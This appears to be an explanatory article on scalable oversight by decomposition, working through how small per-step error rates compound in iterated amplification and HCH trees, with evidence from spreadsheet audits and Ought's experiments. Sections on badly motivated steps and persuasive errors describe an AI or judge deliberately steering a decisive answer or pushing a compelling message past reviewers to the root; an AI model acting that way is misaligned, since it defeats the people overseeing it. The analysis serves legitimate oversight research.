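# How small human error rates add up across large trees of decomposed judgments

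## Decomposition trees and the error rate of a single step

Scalable oversight is the study of how people can supervise AI systems on work that is too large or too difficult for a person to check directly. One family of proposals relies on decomposition. Someone who cannot answer a hard question may still be able to split it into easier ones, give those to other people, and work out an answer from their replies. Those people can split their questions too. This produces a decomposition tree, with the original question at the top (the root), sub-questions on the levels below, and questions small enough to answer outright at the bottom. Answers pass back up the tree, where they are used to answer the questions above them, until the root is answered.

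Each node of a decomposition tree requires a local judgment, such as how to split a question, how to answer it, or what to conclude from the answers to its subquestions. Each judgment is called a step, and the judge who makes it is either a person or a model that has learned to imitate one. No judge has to understand the whole task, which is why decomposition appeals to people who expect to supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. But a large tree can have thousands of steps, and people occasionally make mistakes even on easy ones.

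### Iterated amplification and HCH

*Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) illustrates decomposition with a choice between two designs for a public transit system. A snap judgment would be worth little, and it takes about a decade to see how a transit system turns out. But a person can ask which design is more useful, which costs more and what could go wrong with each. The question about usefulness splits into questions about particular routes and groups of riders, capacity, and delays. The question about cost splits into questions about construction, maintenance and disruption to the city. Lower levels include questions whose answers someone can look up, such as what comparable projects cost. To answer the higher-level questions, the judges have to weigh the lower-level answers against one another, and some of that weighing depends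 on values, such as which risks a city should accept.

Iterated amplification, the method in that paper, uses this kind of splitting to train a model. A person, H, receives a question, asks copies of the current model, X, a few sub-questions, and uses their replies to decide on an answer. If the splitting helps, H and the copies together answer a little better than X alone, though more slowly, so X can be trained on their answers. The cycle then repeats with the improved X. At the start, X answers at random, so H is effectively working alone. X first learns the simple answers that H can give unaided, then helps H answer slightly harder questions, and so on. To save H's time, a second model learns to imitate H's choices.

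Nobody ever runs the full tree, though each round of training in effect adds a level to it. OpenAI noted in a plain-language account of the method that even for the toy problems in the paper, piecing everything together by hand would take an exponential amount of effort.

In 2016 Paul Christiano had already described an idealised form of the arrangement, called HCH ("Humans Consulting HCH"). In HCH, a person named Hugh has a machine that answers any question exactly as he would answer it if he had the machine. Hugh can therefore consult a copy of himself, who can consult further copies. The regress ends if each copy answers what it can and passes on only questions smaller than the one it received. Nobody can build HCH as defined, and trained models can at best approximate it.

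Both schemes address the worry that people cannot judge the output of advanced AI systems. They require people to be trustworthy only on small local judgments, and use the tree to get from those judgments to an overall answer. There is some evidence that this can work. Ought (2020), a research organisation that studied decomposition with human participants, built short structured arguments for claims about film reviews and showed each participant a single step, without the review or the other steps. Participants who saw only the top claim did no better than chance at telling true claims from false ones, while judgments on trees one or two levels deep beat chance across a range of settings. However, Ought claimed success for only some of the arguments, and these trees were small.

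The objection to the reply is that small error rates add up. If a judge is slightly unreliable and the tree requires a thousand judgments, reliability at each step may be a poor guide to reliability at the root.

### A tree of a thousand steps

Suppose that every question splits into ten and that the tree has three levels below the root. It then has 1 + 10 + 100 + 1,000 = 1,111 nodes. If we count the splitting and combining at each node as one step, the tree has 1,111 steps, or roughly 1,000. If the judgment at each step has a 1% chance of being wrong (the per-step error rate, ε), about eleven judgments will be wrong on average.

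An error rate of 1% per step is a somewhat optimistic assumption. Standard figures for similar tasks run from about one to a few percent. J. C. Williams's HEART method (1986), which engineers use to estimate how often plant operators make mistakes, assigns a nominal error rate of 2%, with a range from 0.7% to 4.5%, to a routine, highly practised, rapid task that needs little skill. Curtis Northcutt, Anish Athalye and Jonas Mueller (2021), in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, estimated that at least 3.3% of labels were wrong on average across ten widely used datasets. Neither figure covers splitting questions or weighing replies, which people may well get wrong more often.

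### The series rule

Christiano gave the objection its simplest numerical form in 2016. In his example, a weak decision-maker fails 1% of the time. A stronger one combines ten of its decisions, and any one bad decision spoils the result, so the stronger decision-maker is more capable but fails about 10% of the time. Christiano had in mind an AI agent that occasionally acts against its user's interests, but the same arithmetic applies to a transit planner's wrong cost estimates.

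*Iterated Amplification*, a textbook chapter that retells the example, gives the failure rate as 9.6%. That is the exact value if errors at different steps are independent, meaning that a mistake at one step leaves the odds of a mistake at every other step unchanged. Each step is right with probability 1 − ε. Probabilities of independent events multiply, so all n steps are right with probability (1 − ε)^n. If the whole task succeeds only when every step is right, then

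whole-task failure = 1 − (1 − ε)^n.

For ten independent decisions, each with a 1% error rate, the chance of at least one error is 1 − 0.99^10, or 9.6%. Engineers use the same formula for a series system, which works only while all its parts work, like a string of lamps on a single wire. For longer tasks, the formula gives the following results.

| Per-step error rate (ε) | Expected errors in 100 steps | Whole-task failure, 100 steps | Expected errors in 1,000 steps | Whole-task failure, 1,000 steps |
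|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.1 | about 10% | 1 | 63% |
| 1% | 1 | 63% | 10 | over 99.9% |
| 3% | 3 | 95% | 30 | nearly 100% |

With a 1% error rate per step, the chance of completing 1,000 steps without an error is about one in 23,000. With a 3% error rate, it is about one in 17 trillion.

The figure of 63% appears twice because, for small ε, the failure rate depends almost entirely on nε, the expected number of errors. The rate is close to 1 − e^(−nε), which is 63% when nε is 1. In a tree that splits each question ten ways, every extra level multiplies the number of steps by roughly ten, so a tenfold cut in the error rate offsets only one extra level. At a constant 1% error rate per step, a root with ten sub-questions (11 steps) fails 10% of the time under the series rule. Adding a second level (111 steps) raises this to 67%, and with a third level, failure is almost certain. Christiano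 himself concluded that after enough rounds of combining, the failure probability can approach certainty even if it began exponentially small.

The rule's strictest assumption is that every step must be right, but many errors in real trees never reach the root. For some tasks, though, the assumption is nearly exact. One of the five toy problems that Christiano and colleagues used concerns a permutation, a reshuffling of up to 64 items. The question is where a given item ends up after the same reshuffling is applied k times. For 32 reshufflings, the method splits this into two questions, first where the item is after 16, and then where an item starting from that position is after another 16. Two different items never end up in the same place, so a wrong first answer makes the final one wrong unless a second mistake happens to undo it.

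Accuracy in the experiment fell with each extra level of splitting. The paper gives the reason the series rule would suggest, which is that a correct answer at one level needs several correct answers at the level below. If errors are independent, accuracy at one level is 99%, and each answer above it needs two correct sub-answers, accuracy would be about 98% one level up, 96% two levels up, and 92% three levels up.

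Christiano and colleagues report a slight drop. But their experiments used a hand-written algorithm instead of a person, and the questions at the bottom of each tree received correct answers automatically. Mistakes could come only from the models learning to imitate the algorithm and to answer questions. The result therefore confirms that errors accumulate with depth, but does not show how fast they would accumulate with human judges. Imitation is also a source of error. *Problems with Amplification/Distillation*, a critique of the scheme, raises no real objection to training a faster model on the slower team's answers, but notes that this may introduce small errors. A model that imitates a judge with a 1% error rate may therefore have a somewhat higher rate.

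Related work also studies depth, but in stacks of AI systems where each system oversees a stronger one. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (2025) calculates how many levels give oversight the best chance of succeeding. In its numerical examples, even with the best number of levels, that chance is below 52% for a system 400 Elo points above the weakest overseer. (On the Elo scale, which is used to rate chess players, a 400-point gap means an expected score of about 10 to 1 for the stronger player.) These percentages do not apply to a tree of honest judges who make random errors, because the failures come from overseers facing stronger opponents.

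### The per-step budget

The series rule also works in reverse. Instead of asking what a given error rate does to the root, a designer can fix the whole-task failure that is tolerable, call it δ, and solve for the highest ε that stays within it. This is the per-step budget. Setting (1 − ε)^n equal to 1 − δ gives

ε = 1 − (1 − δ)^(1/n), which is close to δ/n when δ is small.

For a 95% chance of success over 1,000 steps, δ is 0.05 and ε is 0.0051%, or about one error in 20,000 judgments. A judge who errs 1% of the time has an error rate nearly 200 times too high. Even a 50% chance of success allows only about one error in 1,400 judgments, and a 99% chance allows one in 100,000.

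Solving the formula for the number of steps gives the longest task that a judge with a 1% error rate can complete at a given success rate. The limit is five steps for a 95% chance of success and 68 steps for an even chance. The smallest interesting piece of the tree, one question with its ten sub-questions, already exceeds the five-step limit.

An error limit of one in 20,000 is also hard to verify. A judge exactly at the limit would average one mistake in 20,000 test questions, so even a test of that size could not reliably distinguish this judge from one who errs twice as often. Someone must also know the right answers to all the test questions, which is feasible for lookups at the bottom of the tree but much less so for weighing considerations near the top.

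### When errors are not independent

Errors at different steps may not be independent. Judges get tired, misread an instruction and apply the misreading to many steps, or learn from the same textbook with a mistake in it. Two facts hold whether or not the errors are independent.

The expected number of errors is still nε, because expected values add whether or not the errors influence one another. For 1,000 steps with a 1% error rate, it is ten. The probability of at least one error is at most nε, a limit called the union bound. Every run that contains an error adds at least one to the total count, so the share of such runs cannot exceed the average number of errors per run. If a tree with no wrong steps always gives the right answer, the probability that the whole task fails is also at most nε, even when some errors never reach the root.

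Christiano's round figure of 10% is this upper limit, ten decisions times 1%. The combined error rate would reach it if no two of the ten decisions ever went wrong together. Independent errors occasionally overlap, so their combined rate is slightly lower, at 9.6%. The difference hardly matters for short tasks with small error rates, or for the per-step budget. With one error in 20,000 judgments and 1,000 steps, nε is exactly 5%, so a designer who reaches that rate has at least a 95% chance of success however the errors depend on one another.

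With a 1% error rate and 1,000 steps, the upper bound nε on the probability of failure is 10, which is useless because no probability exceeds 1. If every step must be right and we know only the 1% rate, the probability that the whole task fails could be anywhere from 1% to 100%. It is near 1% if the errors all occur in the same few runs.

A judge who makes no mistakes on nine tasks out of ten, but gets one step in ten wrong on the tenth, has an average error rate of 1%. This judge completes a run of 1,000 steps without error 90% of the time, while a judge with the same average rate but independent errors does so only one time in 23,000. Clustering concentrates the same number of errors in fewer runs, so applying the series rule to ε alone can greatly underestimate the chance of a flawless run on a long task.

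Clustering weakens the most obvious remedy, which is to ask several times and take the majority answer. Suppose each step is a yes-or-no question and three independent judges vote on it, each with a 1% error rate. The majority is wrong when at least two of them err, which happens about 0.03% of the time. Now suppose all three votes come from the judge with bad days, on the same day. On a bad day the majority is wrong 2.8% of the time. Averaged over all days, it is wrong on 0.28% of steps, over nine times as often as with independent judges, even though the individual votes are just as accurate on average.

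For voting, the relevant kind of independence is between judges on the same step. Their errors are independent if one judge's mistake doesn't change the probability that another judge errs on that step. Shared errors are those that several judges make on the same question because the question is misleading or the judges have the same bias. In the extreme case, all judges get the same one question in a hundred wrong and every other question right, so a majority of any size has the same 1% error rate as a single judge.

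*Diverse Randomized Agents Vote to Win*, a theoretical paper on teams of computer Go programs, reaches a similar result in a more general model. It proves that a team of many copies of one program must keep making a significant number of mistakes, even though each copy has some randomness, while a team of different programs approaches perfection as it grows. In Christiano and colleagues' version of iterated amplification, copies of a single model answer the sub-questions, and a single imitator of H chooses the sub-questions and combines the answers, so whatever misleads one copy is likely to mislead the others.

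## When an error reaches the final answer and when it is absorbed

In most trees, some wrong answers do no harm because the judge above reaches the right conclusion anyway. If a planner overstates the maintenance bill of one transit design by 5%, and that design costs half as much as its rival, it still comes out cheaper. The pass-up probability, q, is the probability that a wrong answer at one node makes its parent's answer wrong. The series rule is the special case in which q is 1, so every wrong step makes the root wrong.

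How large q is depends mostly on what the parent does with the answers it receives.

### Rules for combining answers

Suppose a judge receives ten answers, each with an independent 1% chance of being wrong, and combines them without making a mistake of their own.

Some conclusions hold only if all ten answers are yes, as when a bridge design must pass ten checks to be safe. When the design is safe, one false answer is enough to reject it, so the judge rejects it 9.6% of the time, the same rate as under the series rule. When the design fails one check, the judge approves it only if that answer is wrong and the other nine are right, which happens 0.9% of the time. When it fails two checks, approval takes two errors and happens about once in 11,000 cases. With the same rule and error rate, nearly every error or almost none can therefore reach the final answer, depending on how many checks the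 design actually fails.

The rule "any suffices" works the opposite way. A judge who asks whether any of ten bus routes crosses a flood zone raises a false alarm 9.6% of the time if none does. If exactly one does, the judge misses it 0.9% of the time. If three do, the judge wrongly concludes that none does only if the answers for all three are wrong.

Under a majority rule, errors are more likely to change the result when the margin is narrow. Suppose a city picks the design that wins on most of eleven criteria. If the true split is six to five, one error among the six can reverse the choice, and the city picks the wrong design about 5.6% of the time. If the split is nine to two, at least four of the nine answers would have to be wrong, which happens roughly once in a million cases.

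If the result depends on parity, meaning whether the number of yes answers is odd or even, flipping any one answer changes it, whatever the other answers are. Few planning questions have this structure, but a chain of reversals does, such as tracking which of two cups hides a ball from yes-or-no answers about whether someone swapped them at each step. The only protection is that a second error undoes the first, which lowers the failure rate for ten answers from 9.6% to 9.1%.

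A judge may also take the maximum, for example by choosing the proposal with the highest estimated benefit. Understating a losing proposal doesn't change the choice, and understating the winner changes it only if the winner's estimate drops below the runner-up's. A large enough overstatement makes any proposal win, so for gross overstatements the maximum works like "any suffices". Small errors also bias the highest estimate upward. If ten proposals are equally good and the estimates have independent, bell-shaped errors, the highest estimate will on average be about 1.5 standard deviations too high.

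Sums and averages pass on every error but dilute it. If ten cost estimates are each off by about $1 million, independently and in either direction, some of the errors cancel and the total is off by about $3.2 million, because the total of independent errors grows with the square root of their number. If all ten are $1 million too low because every estimator forgot inflation, the total is $10 million too low. With 1,000 estimates, the independent errors add up to about $32 million and the shared errors to $1 billion. Averaging divides both by 1,000, which leaves an independent error of about $32,000 and a shared error of $1 million.

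### Influence and noise sensitivity

For yes-or-no answers, mathematicians have standard ways to measure these differences. O'Donnell's textbook (2021) defines the influence of an input as the probability that flipping it flips the output, when all inputs are independent and equally likely to be yes or no. The total influence is the sum of these probabilities over all inputs, which equals the average number of inputs that could each change the output on their own. Noise sensitivity, which accounts for many errors at once, is the probability that the output changes when each input flips independently with probability δ.

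| Rule | Influence of one input | Total influence | Chance that the output changes at δ = 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| All of ten must hold | 0.2% | 0.02 | 0.02% |
| Any of ten suffices | 0.2% | 0.02 | 0.02% |
| Only one of ten counts | 100% for that one, 0 for the rest | 1 | 1% |
| Majority of eleven | 25% | 2.7 | 2.6% |
| Parity of ten | 100% | 10 | 9.1% |

The values in the last column are never more than δ times the total influence, a general result that O'Donnell gives as an exercise. This bound is tighter than the union bound because it counts an error only in the cases where it can change the result.

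The low figures for "all must hold" assume that inputs behave like coin flips. Ten coin flips almost never all come up yes, so the output is nearly always no and an error in one input rarely changes it. But people usually ask whether ten conditions hold when they expect them to. If each condition is true 95% of the time, a given nine of the ten all hold in 63% of cases, and in those cases an error in the tenth changes the answer. To estimate q, a designer has to use the questions the tree will actually be given.

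O'Donnell proves that if a rule produces yes and no equally often on coin-flip inputs, its total influence is at least 1 and its output changes at least as often as any one input does. The best rule of this kind copies a single input, or its opposite, and ignores the rest. So no balanced way of combining unrelated yes-or-no answers absorbs errors by itself. Absorption has to come from the questions, either because the truth is lopsided, as in the nine-to-two split, or because the sub-answers overlap, so that the others outweigh a wrong one.

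Many errors at once can also change the answer even when each input has low influence. Benjamini, Kalai and Schramm (2000), in *Noise Sensitivity of Boolean Functions and Applications to Percolation*, studied a grid in which a coin flip opens or closes each edge, and asked whether an open path joins the left side to the right. On a large grid, no single edge matters much. But if a small fixed share of the edges flips at random, knowing the old configuration is almost no help in predicting whether the new one has a crossing, provided the grid is large enough. Majority is much more stable. At a 1% flip rate, a majority of very many inputs changes only about 6% of the time.

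Benjamini and colleagues point out that, paradoxically, among rules that treat inputs alike and in which an extra yes can never turn the output from yes to no, those with the highest individual influence are the least sensitive to noise. Majority depends only on a count, which scattered flips in both directions barely change. Whether a crossing exists, however, depends on exactly which edges are open. Someone who tests a decomposition tree by planting one error at a time could therefore find that almost none reach the root and still be wrong about a real run, in which about eleven errors occur together.

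Rules with high influence also need more queries to protect against error. *Tight Bounds for Noisy Computation of High-Influence Functions, Connectivity, and Threshold* (Gu, Li and Xu, 2025) analyzes algorithms that can query any of n inputs as often as they like, but each reply is wrong with a fixed probability. If a rule's total influence is proportional to n, as it is for parity, the algorithm needs on the order of n log n queries to get the output right two times in three. The "any suffices" rule needs only on the order of n queries, even though in the worst case, when all the true answers are no, changing any one input would change its output.

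### How errors grow from level to level

With a value for q, it is possible to follow the error rate up the tree. Let p be the probability that a child's answer is wrong. Each child then spoils its parent's answer with probability qp. If the parent has b children whose errors are independent, none of them spoils it with probability (1 − qp)^b. The parent's own step is right with probability 1 − ε. The parent's answer is right if both of these things happen, so the probability that it is wrong is

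p(next) = ε + (1 − ε)[1 − (1 − qp)^b].

At the leaves, p equals ε. Applying the formula three times gives the failure rate at the root of the tree in the running example, which has ten children per node and a 1% error rate per step.

| q | bq | Leaves | Two levels below the root | One level below the root | Root |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.5 | 1% | 1.5% | 1.7% | 1.9% |
| 0.1 | 1 | 1% | 2.0% | 2.9% | 3.9% |
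| 0.3 | 3 | 1% | 3.9% | 12% | 32% |
| 1 | 10 | 1% | 10% | 67% | over 99.9% |

The last row applies the series rule to all 1,111 nodes. The other rows show how much the final answer's accuracy depends on q. If one wrong answer in twenty spoils its parent, a tree with about eleven wrong steps still gives the right answer 98% of the time.

When errors are rare, the formula is approximately p(next) = ε + bqp. Each level adds its own error rate ε and multiplies the error rate of the level below by bq, the average number of times a parent would go wrong if each of its b children were wrong in turn. After three levels, the error rate is about ε(1 + bq + (bq)² + (bq)³).

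If bq is below 1, each term is smaller than the one before and the sum settles near ε/(1 − bq), however deep the tree is. For q = 0.05 that is 2%, so adding levels to the running tree would hardly raise the error rate. If bq is above 1, errors multiply on the way up until the failure rate levels off. For q = 0.3, the approximation gives 40% at the root, against a true figure of 32%, and the rate in a very deep tree levels off near 97%. If bq is exactly 1, each new level at first adds about one percentage point, and the rate slowly rises to about 14%.

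If each node has b children and q is the average influence of a child's answer, the total influence of the combining rule is bq, and the threshold is bq = 1. Total influence is 10 for a parity of ten answers and 2.7 for a majority of eleven, so even majorities amplify rare errors when the sub-questions are unrelated and their true answers are equally likely to be yes or no. Splitting each question into more parts is therefore safe only if each part matters correspondingly less. With twenty children per node, q has to stay below 0.05.

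The tolerable error rate per step also changes with q. To keep the root's failure rate to 5%, the judges in the running tree can make about one error in 20,000 steps if q is 1, one in 800 if q is 0.3, and one in 80 if q is 0.1. Judges who err 1% of the time meet only the last of these limits.

The formula behind these figures assumes that the subtrees under a node are independent, that every node has the same q, and that a second error never repairs the first. Repairs would lower the failure rate, though usually not by much while errors are rare. Shared errors can raise it. A majority or an average absorbs one wrong answer because the others are right, so if the same misunderstanding affects several children at once, q is higher than a test with isolated errors would suggest.

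The formula also assumes that a tree with no wrong steps gives the right answer. Critics of HCH dispute this, arguing that people who each follow sensible local rules could together carry out a computation that none of them understands, and that their good intentions would not carry over to the result. Christiano accepts that well-meaning judges could jointly run a harmful search for solutions, and hopes to build the tree without such a search. If he fails, the root answer can be wrong even when ε = 0.

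What q is for real tasks is an empirical matter, and a later section looks at measured shares of harmless errors.

### Errors near the root and errors in splitting

An error reaches the final answer only if it is passed up at every level between it and the root. With q = 0.3, an error at the root always makes the final answer wrong, while an error one level down has a 30% chance of doing so, an error two levels down has a 9% chance, and an error in a leaf, three levels down, has a 2.7% chance. An error at the root is therefore 37 times as likely to make the final answer wrong as an error in a leaf. With q = 0.1, it is 1,000 times as likely.

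There are also 1,000 leaves and only one root. At q = 0.3, the root contributes about 1 percentage point to the approximate failure rate of 40%, the two middle levels contribute 3 and 9, and the leaves contribute 27. The root is still the best single judgment to check, but making it and its ten children perfect would remove only a tenth of the risk. At q = 0.05, those eleven nodes account for four fifths of the risk. A few careful people near the top can therefore remove most of the risk when q is below the threshold, but above it the leaves have to improve too.

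Mistakes in splitting a question do more damage than their position in the tree alone would suggest. Suppose the judge at the root asks about the two transit designs' usefulness, construction costs and maintenance but forgets the disruption to the city. Every answer may be correct and the recommendation may still be wrong. The judges below cannot notice the omission, because each sees only their own question.

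A badly worded question is just as hard to notice from lower in the tree. If the root's judge asks about peak ridership but needs the annual total, the judges in a subtree of 111 nodes will work on the wrong question. They may answer it perfectly, in which case checking each of the 111 steps would find no error. A wrong instruction that goes to several child nodes also biases their answers in the same direction, and averaging does not remove that bias. If ten estimators receive the same sub-question with an instruction to leave out inflation, all ten figures will be too low.

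The recursion counts a splitting mistake as part of ε at the node where it occurs. This correctly captures how the mistake affects the answers above that node, but omits how it affects the questions below. Splitting a hard question is also harder than looking up a fact, so a single error rate for all nodes is probably most optimistic near the top, where errors do the most damage.

### One badly motivated step

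The errors discussed so far have been honest mistakes. Christiano's ten-decision example sets q at 1, which would be pessimistic for honest mistakes about bus routes but is more plausible for the badly motivated decision-makers he had in mind.

An honest error usually falls somewhere harmless, but a judge who wants the wrong design to win can look for the answer that decides the comparison and shift it just enough to change the outcome. Influence is an average over situations, so it is a poor guide to what someone who chooses the situation can do. For "any of ten suffices", the average influence of an input is 0.2%, but when all ten true answers are no, a single false yes always changes the result.

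Small judgments may also make bad motives harder to spot, because a judge who sees only one sub-question and one reply has little context for noticing that the reply is steering the result. *Prize for probable problems*, which invited objections to Christiano's approach, gave its largest award, $5,000, to Wei Dai, partly for his points about how hard it is to learn corrigibility in small pieces. A corrigible system accepts correction and helps its users stay in control.

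Still, the damage from a deliberately false answer at a leaf can be limited. If a design must pass every safety check and has already failed one, a lie about another check cannot make it pass. If a total is the sum of 1,000 roughly equal costs, and the judge above rejects any figure more than twice the usual size, one dishonest estimator can raise the total by at most about 0.1%, which is too little to reverse a comparison with a 5% gap. But one bad step can corrupt the whole result when the tree computes parity, when every condition must hold and all of them do, or when replies are open-ended and can contain any argument or instruction.

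The tree's failure rate also depends on where the bad motive comes from. If the motive is a fixed trait of the one model that answers every question, a 1% chance of having such a model means a 1% chance of failure. If each step uses a new, randomly chosen decision-maker, the risk compounds with each step. If certain questions trigger the bad behaviour, a tree of a thousand different questions has a thousand chances to include one. This last case seems the most realistic for trained models, and Christiano treats it as a separate problem from random unreliability.

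### Persuasive errors

Critics on AI alignment forums have described a way errors can spread through an HCH tree without anyone intending it. A judge far down the tree ignores the assigned question and replies with a gripping argument that the person at the top urgently needs to know something else. Each judge above finds the argument compelling and passes it on. A judge who receives several such messages forwards the most compelling one, so the message that reaches the root has been selected from a very large number for its persuasiveness, whether or not it is true.

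Even honest judges can pass errors up the tree, because people tend to leave out evidence against their own answers, often without noticing. The omission makes a wrong answer more convincing and therefore more likely to be accepted at the next level.

In the terms used above, the judges are taking a maximum, which lets any gross overstatement through. Suppose ordinary errors occur in 1% of steps and have a q of 0.05. By the recursion, the root then fails 1.9% of the time. Persuasive errors that occur in only one in 10,000 steps but always pass up would, on their own, make the root wrong 10.5% of the time. A test of typical errors could therefore miss the errors that cause most of the root's failures.

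This result depends heavily on the assumption that judges always accept these messages, however. If each judge rejects half of them, so that q is 0.5, the messages make the root wrong only about 1.5% of the time. At q = 0.3, the figure is 0.4%. The critics are right that persuasive errors multiply, since bq is above 1 in both cases. But the errors start at such a low rate that moderately sceptical judges can contain them in a tree with three levels below the root. Each further level would multiply the figure by five at q = 0.5, or by three at q = 0.3, until it saturated.

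The most persuasive answer may well be a true one, since true answers usually outnumber false ones. Suppose that 1% of 1,000 leaf answers are wrong, that the persuasiveness of answers follows a bell curve, and that the single most persuasive answer reaches the root. On average, the best of the ten wrong answers will be about 1.5 standard deviations above the mean, and the best of the 990 right ones about 3.2. For a wrong answer to reach the root about half the time, wrong answers would have to be more persuasive on average by roughly 1.7 standard deviations. They may well have some advantage, since an invented answer does not have to fit the facts. With a million leaves, the advantage needed falls to about 1.0, so persuasive errors do become more likely to reach the root as the tree grows, as the critics say, but only gradually.

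Defenders of decomposition reply that the main weakness is a lack of contact with the world. If judges could run experiments on a good share of the sub-questions, the results would often contradict a compelling falsehood. One critic agreed that an experimental channel would make him much more optimistic. He also thought that judges watching for this kind of selection would probably withstand it, though he had less faith in most people. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) notes that in most research domains, iteration corrects undetected errors because later work often reveals them. An answer that passes up a tree only once isn't checked by later work in this way. The paper also warns that AI agents may make mistakes that differ from human ones and that reviewers may struggle to identify, so a q measured on human errors could be too low for a tree of models.

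Limiting what a reply can contain would also help. A parent that asks for a cost and accepts only a number cannot receive or forward an urgent message for the root. But it also cannot learn that the proposed depot stands on a flood plain if the judge who discovers this was asked only for the price of the land.

Nobody has measured q for persuasive errors in a large tree. Ought's trees of arguments about film reviews had only one or two levels, too few to show whether selection over many levels would gradually eliminate the judges' advantage over chance.

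## Measured accumulation in spreadsheets and other long tasks

### Error rates in spreadsheet cells

Many offices already use spreadsheets as large trees of small judgments. A formula takes its inputs from other cells, which may also hold formulas, and the calculation often ends in a total that someone uses to make a decision. Writing a formula corresponds to a step in the tree, and the total to its root. Auditors can count the mistakes in a finished spreadsheet and correct them one at a time to see what changes.

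*What We Don't Know About Spreadsheet Errors Today* (Raymond Panko, 2016) reports an average cell error rate of 3.9%, or about one wrong cell in 26, from 14 laboratory studies in which 967 people built spreadsheets on their own. Large collections of software inspections show similar rates, with errors in 1.9% to 3.7% of lines of code. Panko puts the usual range for simple but nontrivial mental work, such as writing or calculating, at 1% to 5%.

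According to Panko, error rates hardly fall after the first six months of doing a task. An earlier survey, *Spreadsheet Errors* (2008), describes an experiment by Panko and Sprague with undergraduates and two groups of MBA students, one of which had at least 250 hours of practice building spreadsheets. The groups' error rates ranged from 1.1% to 2.2%, and the differences were not statistically significant. Working together made a larger difference in another experiment, where people working alone got 4.6% of cells wrong and groups of three got 1.0% wrong.

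Panko uses the series rule to calculate that, at an error rate of 3.9% per cell, a chain of 25 linked formula cells produces a wrong total 63% of the time, and a chain of 100 does so 98% of the time. Corporate spreadsheets are often much larger. Legal proceedings over the energy company Enron brought to light 9,120 spreadsheets with formulas, averaging about 2,200 formula cells each.

As evidence for the prediction, Panko cites intensive inspections, mostly by commercial auditing firms, that found errors in 94% of 85 working spreadsheets. The inspections confirm that large spreadsheets usually contain errors, but they don't show how often those errors change the result, since a spreadsheet can contain an error and still have the right total.

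Panko and Sprague's student experiment offers a small test of another part of the rule, the assumption that errors are independent. The three groups had cell error rates of 2.2%, 2.1% and 1.1%, and 35%, 35% and 24% of their spreadsheets, respectively, contained an error. If errors were independent, spreadsheets of about 19, 20 and 25 cells would produce these results. The groups did the same exercise, so the three estimates should be similar, and they are reasonably close. Independence therefore seems a fair approximation for a small task that each person does once.

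### How often an error changes a result

Independence is a much worse approximation for spreadsheets in everyday use. Powell, Lawson and Baker (2008), in *Impact of Errors in Operational Spreadsheets*, report that their earlier audit of 50 such spreadsheets found errors in 0.8% to 1.8% of formula cells, depending on what counts as an error. Those rates may be too low. *The Detection of Human Spreadsheet Errors by Humans versus Inspection (Auditing) Software* (2010) points out that the auditors averaged only 3.25 hours per spreadsheet and may have missed errors that software cannot find.

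In the same audit, each mistake affected about ten cells on average, according to *Error Estimation in Large Spreadsheets using Bayesian Statistics* (2009), presumably because people copy formulas. A spreadsheet with 1,000 formula cells and a 1% cell error rate would then have about ten wrong cells, caused by about one mistake. The chance that such a spreadsheet has no errors is 1 in 23,000 if we treat the cells as independent, but 37% if we treat the mistakes as independent. The series rule gives sensible answers only if n counts separate judgments and excludes cells that inherit one.

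In their later study, Powell and colleagues audited 25 spreadsheets from five organisations. Two researchers examined every spreadsheet independently and then discussed each suspicious cell with the person who had built it. After these discussions, only 117 of the 381 issues the researchers had raised turned out to be errors. To measure the effect of each error, the researchers corrected it and recorded the change in the most important cell that depended on it.

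| Change after correcting the error | Number of errors | Share |
|---|---|---|
| None | 47 | 40% |
| Less than 10% | 47 | 40% |
| 10% to 100% | 15 | 13% |
| More than 100% | 4 | 3% |
| Undefined, because the original value was zero | 4 | 3% |

Many of the 47 harmless errors were references to the wrong cell, which happened to contain the same number as the right one. Such an error could become harmful as soon as either number changed. At the other extreme, one error changed a figure by more than $110 million, and another changed one by more than 400%.

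The share of errors that count as absorbed depends on how accurate the answer has to be. If any change counts as making the answer wrong, 60% of the errors did so. If the answer only has to be within 10%, 17% of the errors made it wrong (19 of the 113 with a defined percentage).

The tree in the running example contains about eleven errors. If each has a 17% chance of making the root wrong, independently of the others, the task fails 85% of the time. If the chance is 60%, it fails 99.9% of the time. For the task to fail only 5% of the time, only about one error in 220 could make the root wrong. Many of the errors in the spreadsheets didn't affect the final result, but far more than one in 220 did.

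The 17% is only a rough guide, and it could be too high or too low. In many cases nothing depended on the wrong cell, so Powell and colleagues measured the change in that cell itself. Many spreadsheets also had hundreds or thousands of results and no single root. Both facts suggest that fewer than 17% of errors would change one particular final answer by a tenth. On the other hand, the builders may already have found and corrected the errors that visibly distorted important results, leaving the milder ones for the auditors. The audit also could not detect mistakes in formulating the problem, which Powell and colleagues think may be the most consequential. And because they corrected one error at a time, they did not measure the combined effect of several errors.

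The errors were also unevenly distributed. The spreadsheets averaged 4.7 errors each. If errors had fallen at random on spreadsheets of equal size, fewer than one spreadsheet in 100 would have had none, but nine of the 25 had none. Two spreadsheets from one organisation contained 66 of the 117 errors, while two others from the same organisation had none. A small consulting company submitted five spreadsheets with no errors.

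Differences in size and complexity explain some of this, and differences between builders probably explain much of the rest. Only 11 of the 25 spreadsheets had errors that changed a result, so a spreadsheet was much more likely to be sound than the average number of errors suggests, as in the earlier example of the judge with bad days. But an organisation benefits from this only if it knows which builders are reliable. Powell and colleagues had the impression that the spreadsheets with the most at stake were not the best. A staffing schedule for a medical practice was nearly perfect, while spreadsheets for calculating a financial firm's taxes, which ran to billions of dollars, were error-prone and hard to understand.

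### Judges who see only one step

Unlike a spreadsheet's builder, the judges in Ought's film-review experiment could not look over the whole task. This makes the experiment a closer match to a large decomposition tree, though it was much smaller. An expert read a review and wrote a claim about it whose chance of being true was either 90% or more, or 10% or less. The expert then supported the claim with subclaims and quotations, and a second expert added quotations that undermined it. Each judge rated how likely one claim was to be true, given only the evidence directly beneath it.

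Ought analysed 49 arguments, 24 for true claims and 25 for false ones. The two-level versions had about four steps on average, and at least four people judged each step. A claim passed only if all its steps passed, so a single wrongly rejected step made a true claim fail.

The results depended on how Ought pooled the judges' ratings and where it set the pass mark. With a rule chosen to accept as many true claims as possible while accepting few false ones, the two-level trees passed 10 of the 24 true claims and one of the 25 false ones, for an accuracy of 69% (34 of 49). But Ought chose this rule after seeing the data. When a step needed a median rating above 75% to pass, accuracy fell to 55%, compared with 51% for rejecting every claim.

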